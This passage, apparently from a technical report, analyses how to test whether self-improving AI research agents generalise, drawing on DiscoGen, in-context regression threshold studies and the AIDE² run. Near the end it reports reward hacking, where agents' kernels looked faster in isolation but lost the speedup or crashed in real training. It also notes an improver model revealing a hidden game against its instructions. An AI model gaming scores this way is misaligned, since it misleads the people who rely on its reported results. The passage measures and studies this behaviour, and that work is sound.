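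They also clustered the tasks into groups with similar rankings. Tasks in which the agent designs a network's architecture were often highly correlated, even across different areas of machine learning. Some tasks from the same area were negatively correlated, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The clusters also depended on the data, since a pattern that was clear on the datasets the agents could experiment on mostly vanished on the hidden ones.

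Goldie and colleagues take these differences as strong evidence of diversity, but each correlation compares rankings of only four entries. If two tasks ranked four entries at random, their correlation would be 0.8 or more one time in six, and −0.8 or less just as often. Noise could therefore produce many of the negative correlations and make clusters vanish on new datasets. The average correlation is also hard to interpret because the baseline had the highest overall rating. If the baseline came first on every task and the three models finished behind it in random order, the average would be 0.6.

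The DiscoGen figure of 0.4 measures something different from the $\rho$ in the formula for the effective number of tasks, though the worked example happens to use the same value. The DiscoGen figure covers pairs of tasks from the whole set, while $\rho$ covers tasks in the same family. It is also based on the performance of different models rather than the gains from a change, and it includes general ability, which $\rho$ leaves out. If each rewrite changed the score by the same amount on every task, the rewrites would rank the same on all tasks, and the correlation between tasks would be 1. But $\sigma_T$ would be zero, so one task would be enough to measure the general gain.

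To get from such correlations to $\rho$, an evaluator could measure the gains from many rewrites on every task. Let $r_w$ be the average correlation between tasks in the same family and $r_b$ the average between tasks in different families. If run noise is negligible, each rewrite's gain is a general part plus the family and task effects above, and these parts are independent with equal variances across tasks,

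$$\rho=\frac{r_w-r_b}{1-r_b}.$$

If $r_b=0.4$, then $\rho$ is 0 when $r_w$ is 0.4, and 0.4 when $r_w$ is 0.64. An average correlation of 0.4 across families is therefore compatible with any $\rho$ from 0 to 1. An outer loop that grades every rewrite on the whole suite already collects most of the data needed to calculate $\rho$, though few loops repeat each task often enough to remove the noise.

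### Coverage

A suite can have a large effective number of tasks and still leave out the work that people care about. The effective number determines how precisely an evaluator can measure the average gain over the kinds of task in the suite, while coverage is the range of those kinds. With fifty independent tasks about training small models, an evaluator can measure the gain on that kind of work precisely but learns little about the gain on designing a chemistry experiment.

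*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes METR's tasks as including machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. But METR acknowledges that the tasks differ systematically from real work, because they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. Adding another hundred families of tidy tasks would narrow the error bars but wouldn't show how agents handle messy ones.

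Choosing tasks only for low correlation can also reduce coverage. The audit of physical AI benchmarks points out that a redundant benchmark may be valuable because it represents abilities that many tasks share. If half of research work consists of similar jobs, a suite should include some of them.

### A scale of distance

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of distance between the tasks an agent improved on and those used to test it. Its six games fall into three categories, based on the capability each mainly requires. Farm, about growing crops for profit, and Combat, a card game, require planning. Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a game of hidden rules, require reasoning. Collecting resources in Minecraft and finding the way out of a maze require exploration. The last column below adds a comparable step for a research agent that improved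 by designing loss functions for image classifiers.

| Level | What is new | Example from the games | Comparable research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Nothing | The same farm again | The same datasets |
| G1 | The instance | A farm with other crops | Similar image datasets |
| G2 | The difficulty | A farm with more crops, plots and days | Images with many more classes and fewer examples |
| G3 | The task, within one capability | From Farm to Combat | Designing an optimizer |
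| G4 | The capability | From Farm to Sweepmine | Finding out why a training run failed |

At G0, the test compares the agent that replays an instance with the agent as it was before it first attempted that instance. At the other levels, it compares the final agent with the original one on the same target tasks.

Xu and colleagues count a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks not used in the improvement process. By that definition, a gain at G1 is evidence of self-improvement, but for a research agent the evidence is weak. A new instance from the same template may be a close copy of the old one, and a gain that appears only on close copies is meta-overfitting.

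The levels put tasks in a sensible order, but the steps between them aren't equal. A Farm instance at the lowest difficulty has four kinds of crop, eight plots and eight days, while one at the highest has 12 kinds of crop, 24 plots and 24 days. Moving between those two could be harder for an agent than switching to an easy new game. The three capabilities are also the designers' own categories. The scores also show that transfer doesn't always weaken from one level to the next.

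### Billions of generated tasks

A task generator such as DiscoGen looks like an easy way to get diversity. A DiscoGen task specifies which parts of an algorithm the agent may change and which datasets it can see. In most of DiscoGen's 14 areas of machine learning, the number of tasks is

$$N=6b\,(2^m-1)(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

Here $m$ is the number of parts, $d$ the number of datasets and $b$ the number of versions of the underlying code. Each dataset can be visible, hidden or unused, which gives the $3^d$. The other terms remove combinations with no visible or no hidden dataset. The 6 comes from multiplying three goals, such as speed or accuracy, by two kinds of starting code.

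The total is about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning, because that area has 17 datasets. Two of these tasks may differ only in whether the research agent can see one extra dataset. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an area first and then a task within it.

The formula shows how much that recommendation matters. If each area is treated as a family and $\rho=0.4$, unlimited tasks are worth at most 35 independent ones when spread evenly over 14 areas, but fewer than three when chosen at random from the full 99 billion. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for gains in DiscoGen, however, and the generated tasks would be worth much more if gains within an area were nearly independent.

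The 14 areas aren't fully separate either. Two branches of reinforcement learning use code adapted from the same library, and versions of the CIFAR-100 image dataset appear in two areas. All the tasks also have the same general layout, with a description file, a script that runs the experiments and a folder for the agent's algorithms. A harness tuned to this layout could improve in every area but lose that advantage on tasks from another source, so testing for this requires tasks that someone else built.

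SelfImprove-Bench's generator has a smaller version of the same problem. It rejects a new instance if its description matches that of an earlier instance, but the description includes the random seed. Two instances with different seeds therefore count as different even if they produce identical games.

### Tasks the language model has already seen

Even if the outer loop has never used a task, the language model's training data can include the task or its solution, which is called contamination. Goldie and colleagues consider this a particular risk for competition tasks such as those in MLE-Bench, because agents may reproduce public solutions instead of doing the research.

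Contamination can make scores rise together on tasks from unrelated fields. For example, an instruction to recall published solutions may raise scores on famous problems in vision, language and biology. An evaluator who groups these tasks by field will see a broad and consistent gain, even though it comes from their solutions being public.

Memorization can also hide a real improvement. If the original agent has already memorized a near-perfect solution, a better search method can barely raise the score. Comparing two agents with the same language model removes any advantage that both get from memorization, but not differences in how well their harnesses bring out what the model has memorized.

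DiscoGen reduces the risk by creating the hidden part of a task only after the agent has finished its work, so the agent can't tune its algorithm to the hidden datasets. But many of those datasets, such as CIFAR-100, are famous, as are the methods that work on them, so the language model has already encountered them in training even when the combination is new. Goldie and colleagues therefore plan a private version of their test set, with datasets that they will not name publicly.

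An evaluator can pair each task from after the model's training cutoff with a similar older task. A gain that is large on the older tasks and small on the newer ones suggests that the rewrite helps the agent recall material from the model's training. The tasks in each pair need similar difficulty and room for improvement, since newer tasks may simply be harder. The newer tasks may need replacing for the next language model, which may have seen them in training.

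## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Researchers can measure how many tasks a real system needs before it becomes general by training the same kind of system on different numbers of tasks and testing each version on new ones. Worst-case theory can't provide this number. In the most precise experiment of this kind, a small neural network needed more than 16,000 tasks before extra training made it more general instead of less. A much smaller experiment on research agents compared 1, 5, 10 and 30 tasks, and its results favour 30.

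### Levels of a video game

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, first studied this question with video games. An agent that keeps playing the same few levels can memorise the right moves for each. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, and later a larger collection called Procgen, in which a program generates the levels. This let them train agents on different numbers of levels and test them all on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and this gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew.

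New levels of a game have the same rules and controls as the old ones, so they are closer to new datasets for a familiar problem than to new research problems. Goldie and colleagues cite this work as a model for DiscoGen.

### Learning to learn from a prompt

Later experiments used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. The trained weights correspond to a research agent's harness, as in the earlier comparison with meta-learning.

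Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that a network trained this way may learn a general method, memorise its training tasks or fail to learn at all, depending on its size, the number of tasks and the details of the training. They also found that the size of the network's memory while it processes the prompt limits its ability more than its number of weights does.

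### Memorising and general solutions to regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem so simple that they could write down both the memorising solution and the general one. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf w$. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input $\mathbf x$ and an output

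$$y=\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf x+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. It has to predict the output for each new input from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random from a normal distribution, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

The best possible predictor for the $M$ training tasks compares the examples with every known task and averages the known answers:

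$$\hat{\mathbf w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)\top}\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

The weight $p_i$ is large if known task $i$ fits the examples well. This is the memorising solution. The best predictor for all tasks from the distribution, including new ones, is ridge regression, which calculates the answer from the examples alone:

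$$\hat{\mathbf w}=\big(\mathbf X^{\top}\mathbf X+\sigma^2\mathbf I\big)^{-1}\mathbf X^{\top}\mathbf y.$$

Here $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf y$ contain the inputs and outputs seen so far, and $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix.

The difference is easy to see when each task is a line described only by its slope. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of −1, 0.5 and 2, and a new task has a slope of 1.2. After 16 typical examples, the memorising solution puts about 99% of its weight on 0.5, the nearest training slope, and further examples increase that weight. Ridge regression estimates about 1.18 from the same examples. A harness that matches each new dataset to the closest stored recipe would fail in the same way as the memorising solution.

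### What changes at the threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising solution: it was nearly optimal on its training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its error on new tasks fell much faster than the memorising solution's, and with enough of them it matched ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then kept the tasks fixed and gave the network more examples of each. The standard run used 128 million sequences of examples, or about 7,800 per task with 16,384 tasks, and they repeated it with two and four times as many. The extra data made the network's predictions less like those of ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and more like them when there were 32,768 or more. The crossover was in the same place when they doubled the length of training instead of the batch size.

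The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks above which extra training moves a network towards the general method instead of away from it. The error on new tasks falls smoothly as the number of tasks grows, without a sudden drop at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues expect a sharp change only in the limit of unlimited data per task. A network trained on 1,024 tasks does better on new tasks than the memorising solution, but it is below the threshold, so more training on those tasks moves it away from the general method.

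They also followed a smaller network through its training. Below the threshold, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression, then turned away as it learned the individual tasks. The time to this turning point grew with the number of tasks, roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks almost doubled it. With enough tasks there was no turning point, even when training lasted four times as long. On a small set of tasks, then, a network can learn a fairly general solution before it memorises the tasks, and stopping training early preserves more of that generality.

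### Why memorising gives way to a general method

The memorising solution always has a lower error on the training tasks than ridge regression does, so when the network became general, it did slightly worse on those tasks than it could have.

One possible explanation is that the network had no room to store thousands of tasks precisely, so it kept a blurred memory of them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by building a memorising solution that replaced each known task with a small cloud of similar tasks, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this solution, so it must have learned more than an imprecise list of tasks.

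However, adding layers or width to the small network raised the threshold, presumably because a network with more capacity can memorise more tasks. Adding width to the standard network did not change the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it but also made the predictions less accurate. Raventós and colleagues suggest that training has a built-in preference for simpler solutions, which would favour one formula over a list of thousands of tasks, but they don't identify the mechanism.

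The threshold also rose with the number of values the network had to estimate in each task.

| Network | Numbers per task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 tasks |
| 8 layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 tasks |
| 12 layers | 8 | 16,000 tasks |
| 12 layers | 16 | 33,000 tasks |
| 12 layers | 32 | 66,000 tasks |

Doubling the size of each task roughly doubled the threshold. This increase is modest because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of values, and a memorising solution would need examples from much of that range. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes, while the memorising solution got steadily worse. Learning a general method may therefore take far fewer tasks than covering everything the method can solve.

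### Discovering algorithms from many environments

These experiments trained a predictor. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues came closer to automated research in a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Their system used the results of many agents in many environments to learn an update rule, the procedure a reinforcement-learning agent uses to change its behaviour after each batch of experience. A rule learned from a larger and more varied set of environments did better on unseen benchmarks than one learned from Atari games alone. The larger set had both more environments and new kinds of environment, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of number from that of variety.

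### How DiscoGen builds a task

Goldie and colleagues varied the number of tasks for a research agent. They generated the tasks with DiscoGen, which builds each one from a short file of settings.

In one example, the agent must design the loss function and the network of a reinforcement-learning system. It can run experiments in two environments, a simulated robot called Ant and a simplified Atari game called Freeway. Its score comes from two other environments, Pusher and Craftax. The optimizer, the training loop and the other parts stay fixed, and the two editable files initially contain only a description of their inputs and outputs.

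When the agent finishes, DiscoGen rebuilds every file except the agent's algorithm and runs that algorithm on the hidden datasets. The rebuild overwrites any changes the agent made to the scoring code, so those changes can't improve its result.

The settings also affect how difficult the tasks are. Goldie and colleagues tried all 63 combinations of editable parts in one area of reinforcement learning. For each of three language models, the share of attempts that produced a valid algorithm fell as the number of editable parts rose. In a separate test across several areas, one of the models succeeded in 92.4% of attempts when it started from working code and in 75.4% when it started from empty files.

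### Thirty updates to a prompt

The experiment improves one part of the harness, the agent's prompt. The agent uses DeepSeek-V3.2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as the improver and rewrites the prompt 30 times. Before each rewrite, it receives the current prompt, the three before it and their scores on both visible and hidden datasets, along with up to 15 older scores. Its instructions are to find a general prompt that will raise performance on the hidden datasets of many tasks.

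All four conditions have 30 updates, so those with more tasks have fewer updates on each. The improver gets 30 updates on a single task, six on each of five tasks, three on each of ten, or one on each of 30. The tasks come from ten of DiscoGen's 14 domains. The updates use no tasks from the other four, which are multi-agent reinforcement learning, offline reinforcement learning (which learns from recorded data), neural cellular automata, and predicting the movements of vehicles and pedestrians.

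Goldie and colleagues then tested the four prompts on DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks. They rated them with Elo scores, which come from chess and depend on how often each prompt beats the others. A prompt with rating $R_1$ should beat one with rating $R_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_2-R_1)/400}}.$$

The table gives the ratings, with 95% intervals for the hidden datasets. "Seen" means the ten domains the tasks came from, although the one-task prompt was trained on a task from only one of them.

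| Tasks | Seen domains, hidden datasets | Held-out domains, hidden datasets | Seen domains, visible datasets | Held-out domains, visible datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 (940–990) | 983 (954–1011) | 955 | 979 |
| 5 | 978 (955–1002) | 994 (966–1022) | 1063 | 985 |
| 10 | 991 (967–1014) | 1000 (973–1028) | 935 | 1031 |
| 30 | 1067 (1042–1093) | 1024 (995–1052) | 1047 | 1005 |

On hidden datasets, the rating rises with the number of training tasks in both groups of domains. In the seen domains, the 30-task prompt is rated 102 points higher than the one-task prompt, so it should win about 64% of their comparisons. Most of that lead appears between 10 and 30 tasks, and the intervals for 1, 5 and 10 tasks overlap heavily.

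In the held-out domains the lead is 41 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two ratings were independent, a gap of 41 points would be about two standard errors. They aren't independent, because a win for one prompt is a loss for another. This makes the gap more uncertain, so the evidence for a difference is borderline.

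The ratings on the visible datasets show no such trend. In the seen domains, the five-task prompt has the highest rating and the ten-task prompt the lowest. This isn't a failure of the method, because the improver's goal was performance on hidden datasets. But an evaluator who looked only at the datasets the agent had experimented on would have missed the trend.

### One prompt for each number of tasks

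Goldie and colleagues publish four optimised prompts, one for each number of tasks, which implies that they ran the optimisation only once for each number. The intervals come from resampling the test comparisons, so they don't include variation between reruns of the outer loop.

This matters most for the one-task row, because its single task was drawn at random. That task involved simplified Atari games, and another might have led to a better or worse prompt. If the number of tasks made no difference and each run produced a prompt of random quality, the quality of the four prompts would still rise with the number of tasks one time in 24. The held-out domains aren't an independent check, because they test the same four prompts. A convincing comparison would need several runs per row, each with a new draw of tasks.

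The contents of the prompts make it more plausible that task count had an effect. The one-task prompt is supposed to guide research in any area of machine learning, but most of it concerns the game Breakout. It gives target scores for Breakout and Freeway and recommends specific values for network size and the amount of random exploration. It also names Asterix, a hidden game, although the improver was told not to reveal the hidden datasets. The five-task prompt contains ready-made code for reinforcement learning and a long procedure for rescaling data in regression problems. According to Goldie and colleagues, prompts developed on more tasks place more emphasis on broad principles of discovery and machine learning.

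The one-task prompt came last in the seen domains even though it had an advantage in part of the test. DiscoBench's tasks in two areas of reinforcement learning use the same four games, with the same two hidden, so those tests weren't entirely new to it. Two of the four held-out domains are also forms of reinforcement learning. Some of the prompt's advice could still apply there, which may be one reason why the gap is smaller in the held-out domains.

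The experiment has other limits:

- The Elo ratings are relative. In each column they average 1,000, and the comparison includes no unoptimised prompt. The 30-task prompt may have improved the agent, or the one-task prompt may have made it worse.
- The ratings penalise failed attempts, so a prompt can gain points by helping the agent write valid code more often. In the held-out domains, the success rate rose from 65.0% with one task to 72.3% with 30. Part of the trend may therefore reflect fewer broken programs instead of better algorithms.
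- The held-out test covers only four domains. DiscoBench has 24 tasks in them, and if gains within a domain had a correlation of 0.4, these would be worth about eight independent tasks.

### When a second benchmark barely helps

Adding training tasks may help little if they don't vary in the way new tasks will. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a network to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. The network doesn't improve the agents, but the experiment shows how learning from one or two benchmarks transfers to a third.

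The network takes the agent's actions and the responses to them as input, and maps each attempt to a point in an abstract space. For a new task, it is given four successful attempts and four failed ones. It then predicts whether another attempt succeeded based on whether its point is closer to the average success or the average failure. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the network ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

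The three benchmarks are Tau2-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). None of the test tasks appeared in training. The last column is for a network with random weights, which can still use the eight labelled attempts.

| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on one other benchmark | Trained on both others | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
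| Tau2-Bench | 0.923 | 0.763 or 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.879 | 0.745 or 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic | 0.793 | 0.617 or 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

Training on a second benchmark raised the AgentClinic score by less than 0.01. It helped slightly more on Tau2-Bench, and on BFCLv3 the score fell between the scores from training on each benchmark alone. In every case the trained network did worse than the untrained network. AgentClinic scores are low partly because an attempt's outcome often depends on the final diagnosis and not on the steps before it, but this affects the untrained network too.

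Gill and colleagues also trained the network on attempts by one or two language models and tested it on attempts by a third. Training on two models instead of one raised the average score from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached when training included the third model. The tasks were the same throughout, so this gain came from the variety of models. Adding a second benchmark to the training data, however, didn't help the network on a third.

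In a preliminary experiment by Gill and colleagues, the longer the network trained on one benchmark, the worse it did on the other two, which resembles the regression result below the threshold. The average score was 0.740 with no training, 0.716 after 800 training episodes, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. Each figure comes from a single run, but the score fell at each step.

### Whether the threshold carries over to research agents

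The figure of 16,000 tasks is specific to one network and one kind of regression. In the same study, the threshold ranged from about 2,000 to 66,000 tasks, depending on the network and the size of the tasks. No one has run a comparable experiment on a research agent with thousands of tasks. The DiscoGen results go up to only 30 tasks, with no sign of levelling off, so they can't show whether a threshold exists for research agents or where it would be.

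Self-improving research agents probably need fewer tasks than the regression networks did. Those networks started with random weights and had to learn ridge regression from data. A language model can already hold out validation data, tune a learning rate and keep notes on failed attempts. The improver only has to choose among general methods and describe them, which may take a few dozen tasks. An outer loop also makes far fewer changes than network training does. With 30 or 100 rewrites, it may stop before the point where the regression networks began to shift from the general solution towards the memorised one.

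But prior knowledge also makes memorising easier. The regression network needed many examples to memorise a task, while an improver can read one log from a dataset and write a rule for that dataset in its next rewrite. The one-task DiscoGen prompt became a guide to Breakout after only 30 updates. A short outer loop is therefore weak protection against memorising.

Research tasks also differ in more ways than regression tasks do. In the regression experiment, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, and the tasks differed only in the values of eight numbers. Research tasks differ in their data, code, running time and type of problem, and people want agents that can handle types of problem that no suite includes. The results from *Divergent Paths* suggest that many tasks from two sources may be a poor substitute for tasks from many sources.

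Repeating the regression experiment directly with research agents would take too much computing time. If each task took an hour, one agent would need almost two years to attempt 16,384 tasks once, and an outer loop that tested 100 rewrites of the agent on every task would need about 187 years. Many machines could share the work, but the total computing time would be the same.

For research agents, the method Raventós and colleagues used to find the threshold is more useful than the number itself. They kept the tasks fixed, trained for longer and checked whether performance on new tasks improved or declined. Someone running an outer loop can do the same by saving the agent at several points and testing each version on fresh tasks that are not used to choose which version to keep. If the selection score keeps rising while the fresh score falls, as in some of the EMHO runs described earlier,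 more rounds on the same suite are making the agent less general, and the loop needs more varied tasks or an earlier stop. If both scores keep rising, the suite is varied enough for the amount of optimisation so far, at least for the kinds of task in the fresh set.

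## Whether improved research agents keep their gains on new tasks

Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² on new tasks. They took the agent from three points in its development (the start, step 47 and step 85) and ran each version on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Both later versions beat the starting agent on all four. This is probably the best public evidence that a self-improving research agent can keep its gains on new tasks. But most of these tasks were similar in kind to the selection tasks, and only one task supports the claim that the gains extend to other kinds of task.

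### The AIDE² run

The selection tasks belong to three families. In machine-learning engineering, the agent trains a model to do well on a metric. In heuristic algorithm engineering, it works on combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, where improving the heuristic gradually improves the answer. In harness engineering, it improves the prompts, memory and feedback loops of another AI system. Srikanth and colleagues don't say how many tasks the suite contains.

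The starting agent is a simplified version of AIDE, the older research agent also used in the MLE-bench experiments. It runs on Gemini 3 Flash and always builds on its highest-scoring program. The improver is the commercial research agent of Weco AI, the company behind the study. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7, and Weco's engineers developed it over two years. The study also uses it as the standard of comparison.

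Over 99 proposals, the best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The loop accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Weco's own agent scored 0.749 on the same suite.

The final agent searches differently from the original. It writes each first draft under one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and every revision inherits the strategy of the program it came from. In 70% of steps the agent picks a strategy by UCB1, a rule that in its standard form chooses the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

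$$\bar x_s+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_s}}.$$

Here $\bar x_s$ is the strategy's average score so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. The agent retries strategies that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also tries to improve its best program using a different strategy, which helps when the leading approach stalls.

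The other large change replaces the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on one external benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others. If at least 15% of its programs have bugs, the agent also adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts.

None of these mechanisms refers to a particular dataset, so they could plausibly help elsewhere. The accepted changes also include a rule that was supposed to stop the agent from picking a program with a lucky score, but the rule leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. It never affected a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the external tests.

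### How much of the rise could be luck

The main run accepted seven rewrites, and two complete reruns accepted two and four, for a total of 13. Three null loops, in which nothing improves, would accept about 12.6, so the number of acceptances is not evidence of improvement.

The timing of the accepted rewrites is more informative. After the first 25 proposals, a null loop would accept 1.3 more rewrites on average. The main run accepted five more, which a null loop does about 1% of the time. The cutoff of 25 is arbitrary, and the run with the most acceptances out of three will tend to look unusual by chance, but luck in individual runs probably doesn't fully explain the result.

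The rise is also probably too large to come from noise alone. Noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 per grade to produce a rise of 0.075 over 100 versions. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of up to 0.007 as within noise but don't say so of a difference of 0.021, which suggests that the standard deviation is below 0.03.

A chance fit to the suite is harder to rule out. With the earlier value of $\sigma_T=0.20$, picking the best of 100 equally good agents on 45 independent tasks would also raise the score by 0.075, even if every grade were exact. With fewer tasks, the rise would be larger. The suite's size is unknown, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the gain is due to chance. The argument for a general improvement therefore depends on the external tests.

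### Four external benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks belong to task families that the selection suite also covers, but none of their tasks appeared in the suite. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from AtCoder programming contests, and MLE-Bench uses Kaggle competitions. FML-Bench has machine-learning research tasks in realistic code bases, on subjects such as privacy and continual learning. In the fourth benchmark, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model. The selection suite contained no weather forecasting or physics simulation.

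| Benchmark | Tasks × repeats | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile from 0 to 1 | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, normalised improvement (%) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
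| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. On the first three benchmarks, the final agent leads the starting agent by three to eight times the standard error of the difference. If an agent with no general improvement were equally likely to win or lose on each benchmark, it would win all four one time in 16. This test is weak, but it treats each benchmark as a single observation and doesn't depend on the standard errors.

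The error bars mostly reflect noise between runs. When Srikanth and colleagues compare agents on FML-Bench, they calculate the error from the averages of the three repeats, which treats the 18 tasks as fixed. The MLE-Bench errors must be similar, because a standard error of 0.005 could cover variation between 22 competitions only if an agent's percentile differed between them by no more than about 0.02, which is implausible.

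The gain of 0.044 on MLE-Bench is therefore well established for those 22 competitions but less certain for Kaggle competitions in general. If the true gain varied between competitions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the full standard error would be about 0.025, and the gain would be just under two standard errors above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the gain would be only one standard error above zero. Results for individual competitions would show how much the gain varies, but the paper gives only averages.

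On three of the four benchmarks, each run had a fixed budget in dollars, so shorter prompts allowed more attempts. On FML-Bench, each run had a limit of 100 steps instead, and the final agent still gained 4.9 points, so it also made better use of each step. Five of the starting agent's 54 runs on FML-Bench stopped early because the prompt no longer fitted into the language model's context window, which never happened with the later agents. Some of the improvement therefore came from fixing a weakness in the starting agent, which is a real gain but one that another loop could make only once.

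The gains also carried over to other language models. The FML-Bench runs used GPT-5.4, and Srikanth and colleagues separately compared the starting and final agents with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better with all three models, and it scored higher with Gemini 3 Flash (1858) than the starting agent did with the much stronger Fable 5 (1796). The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the two agents' scores with Fable 5 were within a standard error of each other.

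Between step 47 and step 85, the loop accepted two more rewrites, so the selection grade rose again. Of the external scores, only ALE-Bench clearly rose. MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 scores fell slightly, and the FML-Bench score hardly changed. The later rewrites brought no measurable benefit on three of the four benchmarks, though the agent didn't become less general overall.

Srikanth and colleagues report external tests only for agents from the main run, which had the most accepted rewrites. The tests are good evidence about those agents but much weaker evidence about how often the method would produce agents like them, because nobody has reported whether the final agents of the two reruns also transfer to new tasks.

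### One weather-forecasting task

The largest relative gain came on the least familiar task, the weather model. In all three repeats, both later agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods and ended with almost the same score. The starting agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The later agents are clearly better at this task and much more reliable.

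Results on one new task provide little evidence about other unfamiliar tasks, even if repeated runs agree perfectly. A single task can also exaggerate a difference between agents. If a problem has one very good solution that is moderately hard to find, a small improvement in search can turn an occasional success into a regular one. The average score then jumps, although the agent may be only slightly better at research. The same improvement might produce a modest gain on a problem with several partial solutions. Testing the agents on twenty problems from fields outside the selection suite would show which result is more typical.

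### The company's own product as the baseline

Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the final agent matches or beats two years of human engineering on Weco's own product, so it matters how good that product is. On FML-Bench, the product scored higher than six other research agents, including AIRA and two versions of the AI Scientist, although the differences among the leading agents were small compared with the noise. Srikanth and colleagues left out a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, because its designers had introduced it together with the benchmark.

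This check supports the baseline on FML-Bench, where the final agent and Weco's agent are practically tied, at 19.9 and 19.6. The final agent clearly wins only on ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, where the study includes no outside agent. On ALE-Bench, Weco's agent scored slightly below the simplified agent that the loop started from, so it is a weak baseline there. On MLE-Bench, the final agent leads by 0.014, about one standard error.

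Comparing the improved agent with the starting agent is more useful for detecting meta-overfitting. It shows whether the gains from the self-improvement loop appear on new tasks, and the result doesn't depend on the quality of another product.

### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They used KernelBench, whose tasks involve writing faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips. KernelBench tasks weren't in the selection suite either.

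Each agent optimised a program, called a kernel, for speed in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then inserted the kernel into the training code of a real language model, image transformer or convolutional network. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and model, and counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

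The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (21 of 38 cases) to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85 (12 of 38). The overall drop would be a little over two standard errors if the cases were independent, but many of them probably aren't, since they share three models. Weco's agent had a rate of 39%, so the final agent leads it by only three cases.

The private grade may have favoured this change, because a rewrite that exploits public scores gains nothing from it. The final agent's prompts also contain a reminder that a private test will score the solution. But a kernel with no speedup can't count as reward hacking, so an agent that found fewer speedups would also have a lower reward-hacking rate. The paper doesn't report the kernels' actual speed in training, which would show whether the final agent's work was better or only more cautious.

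### Training methods from a single development task

Two studies at Anthropic tested whether discoveries made by AI research agents work on new problems. The agents developed methods for training other models and didn't rewrite themselves, so the results show whether a method can work beyond the tasks used to find it, but not whether an agent has become better at finding methods.

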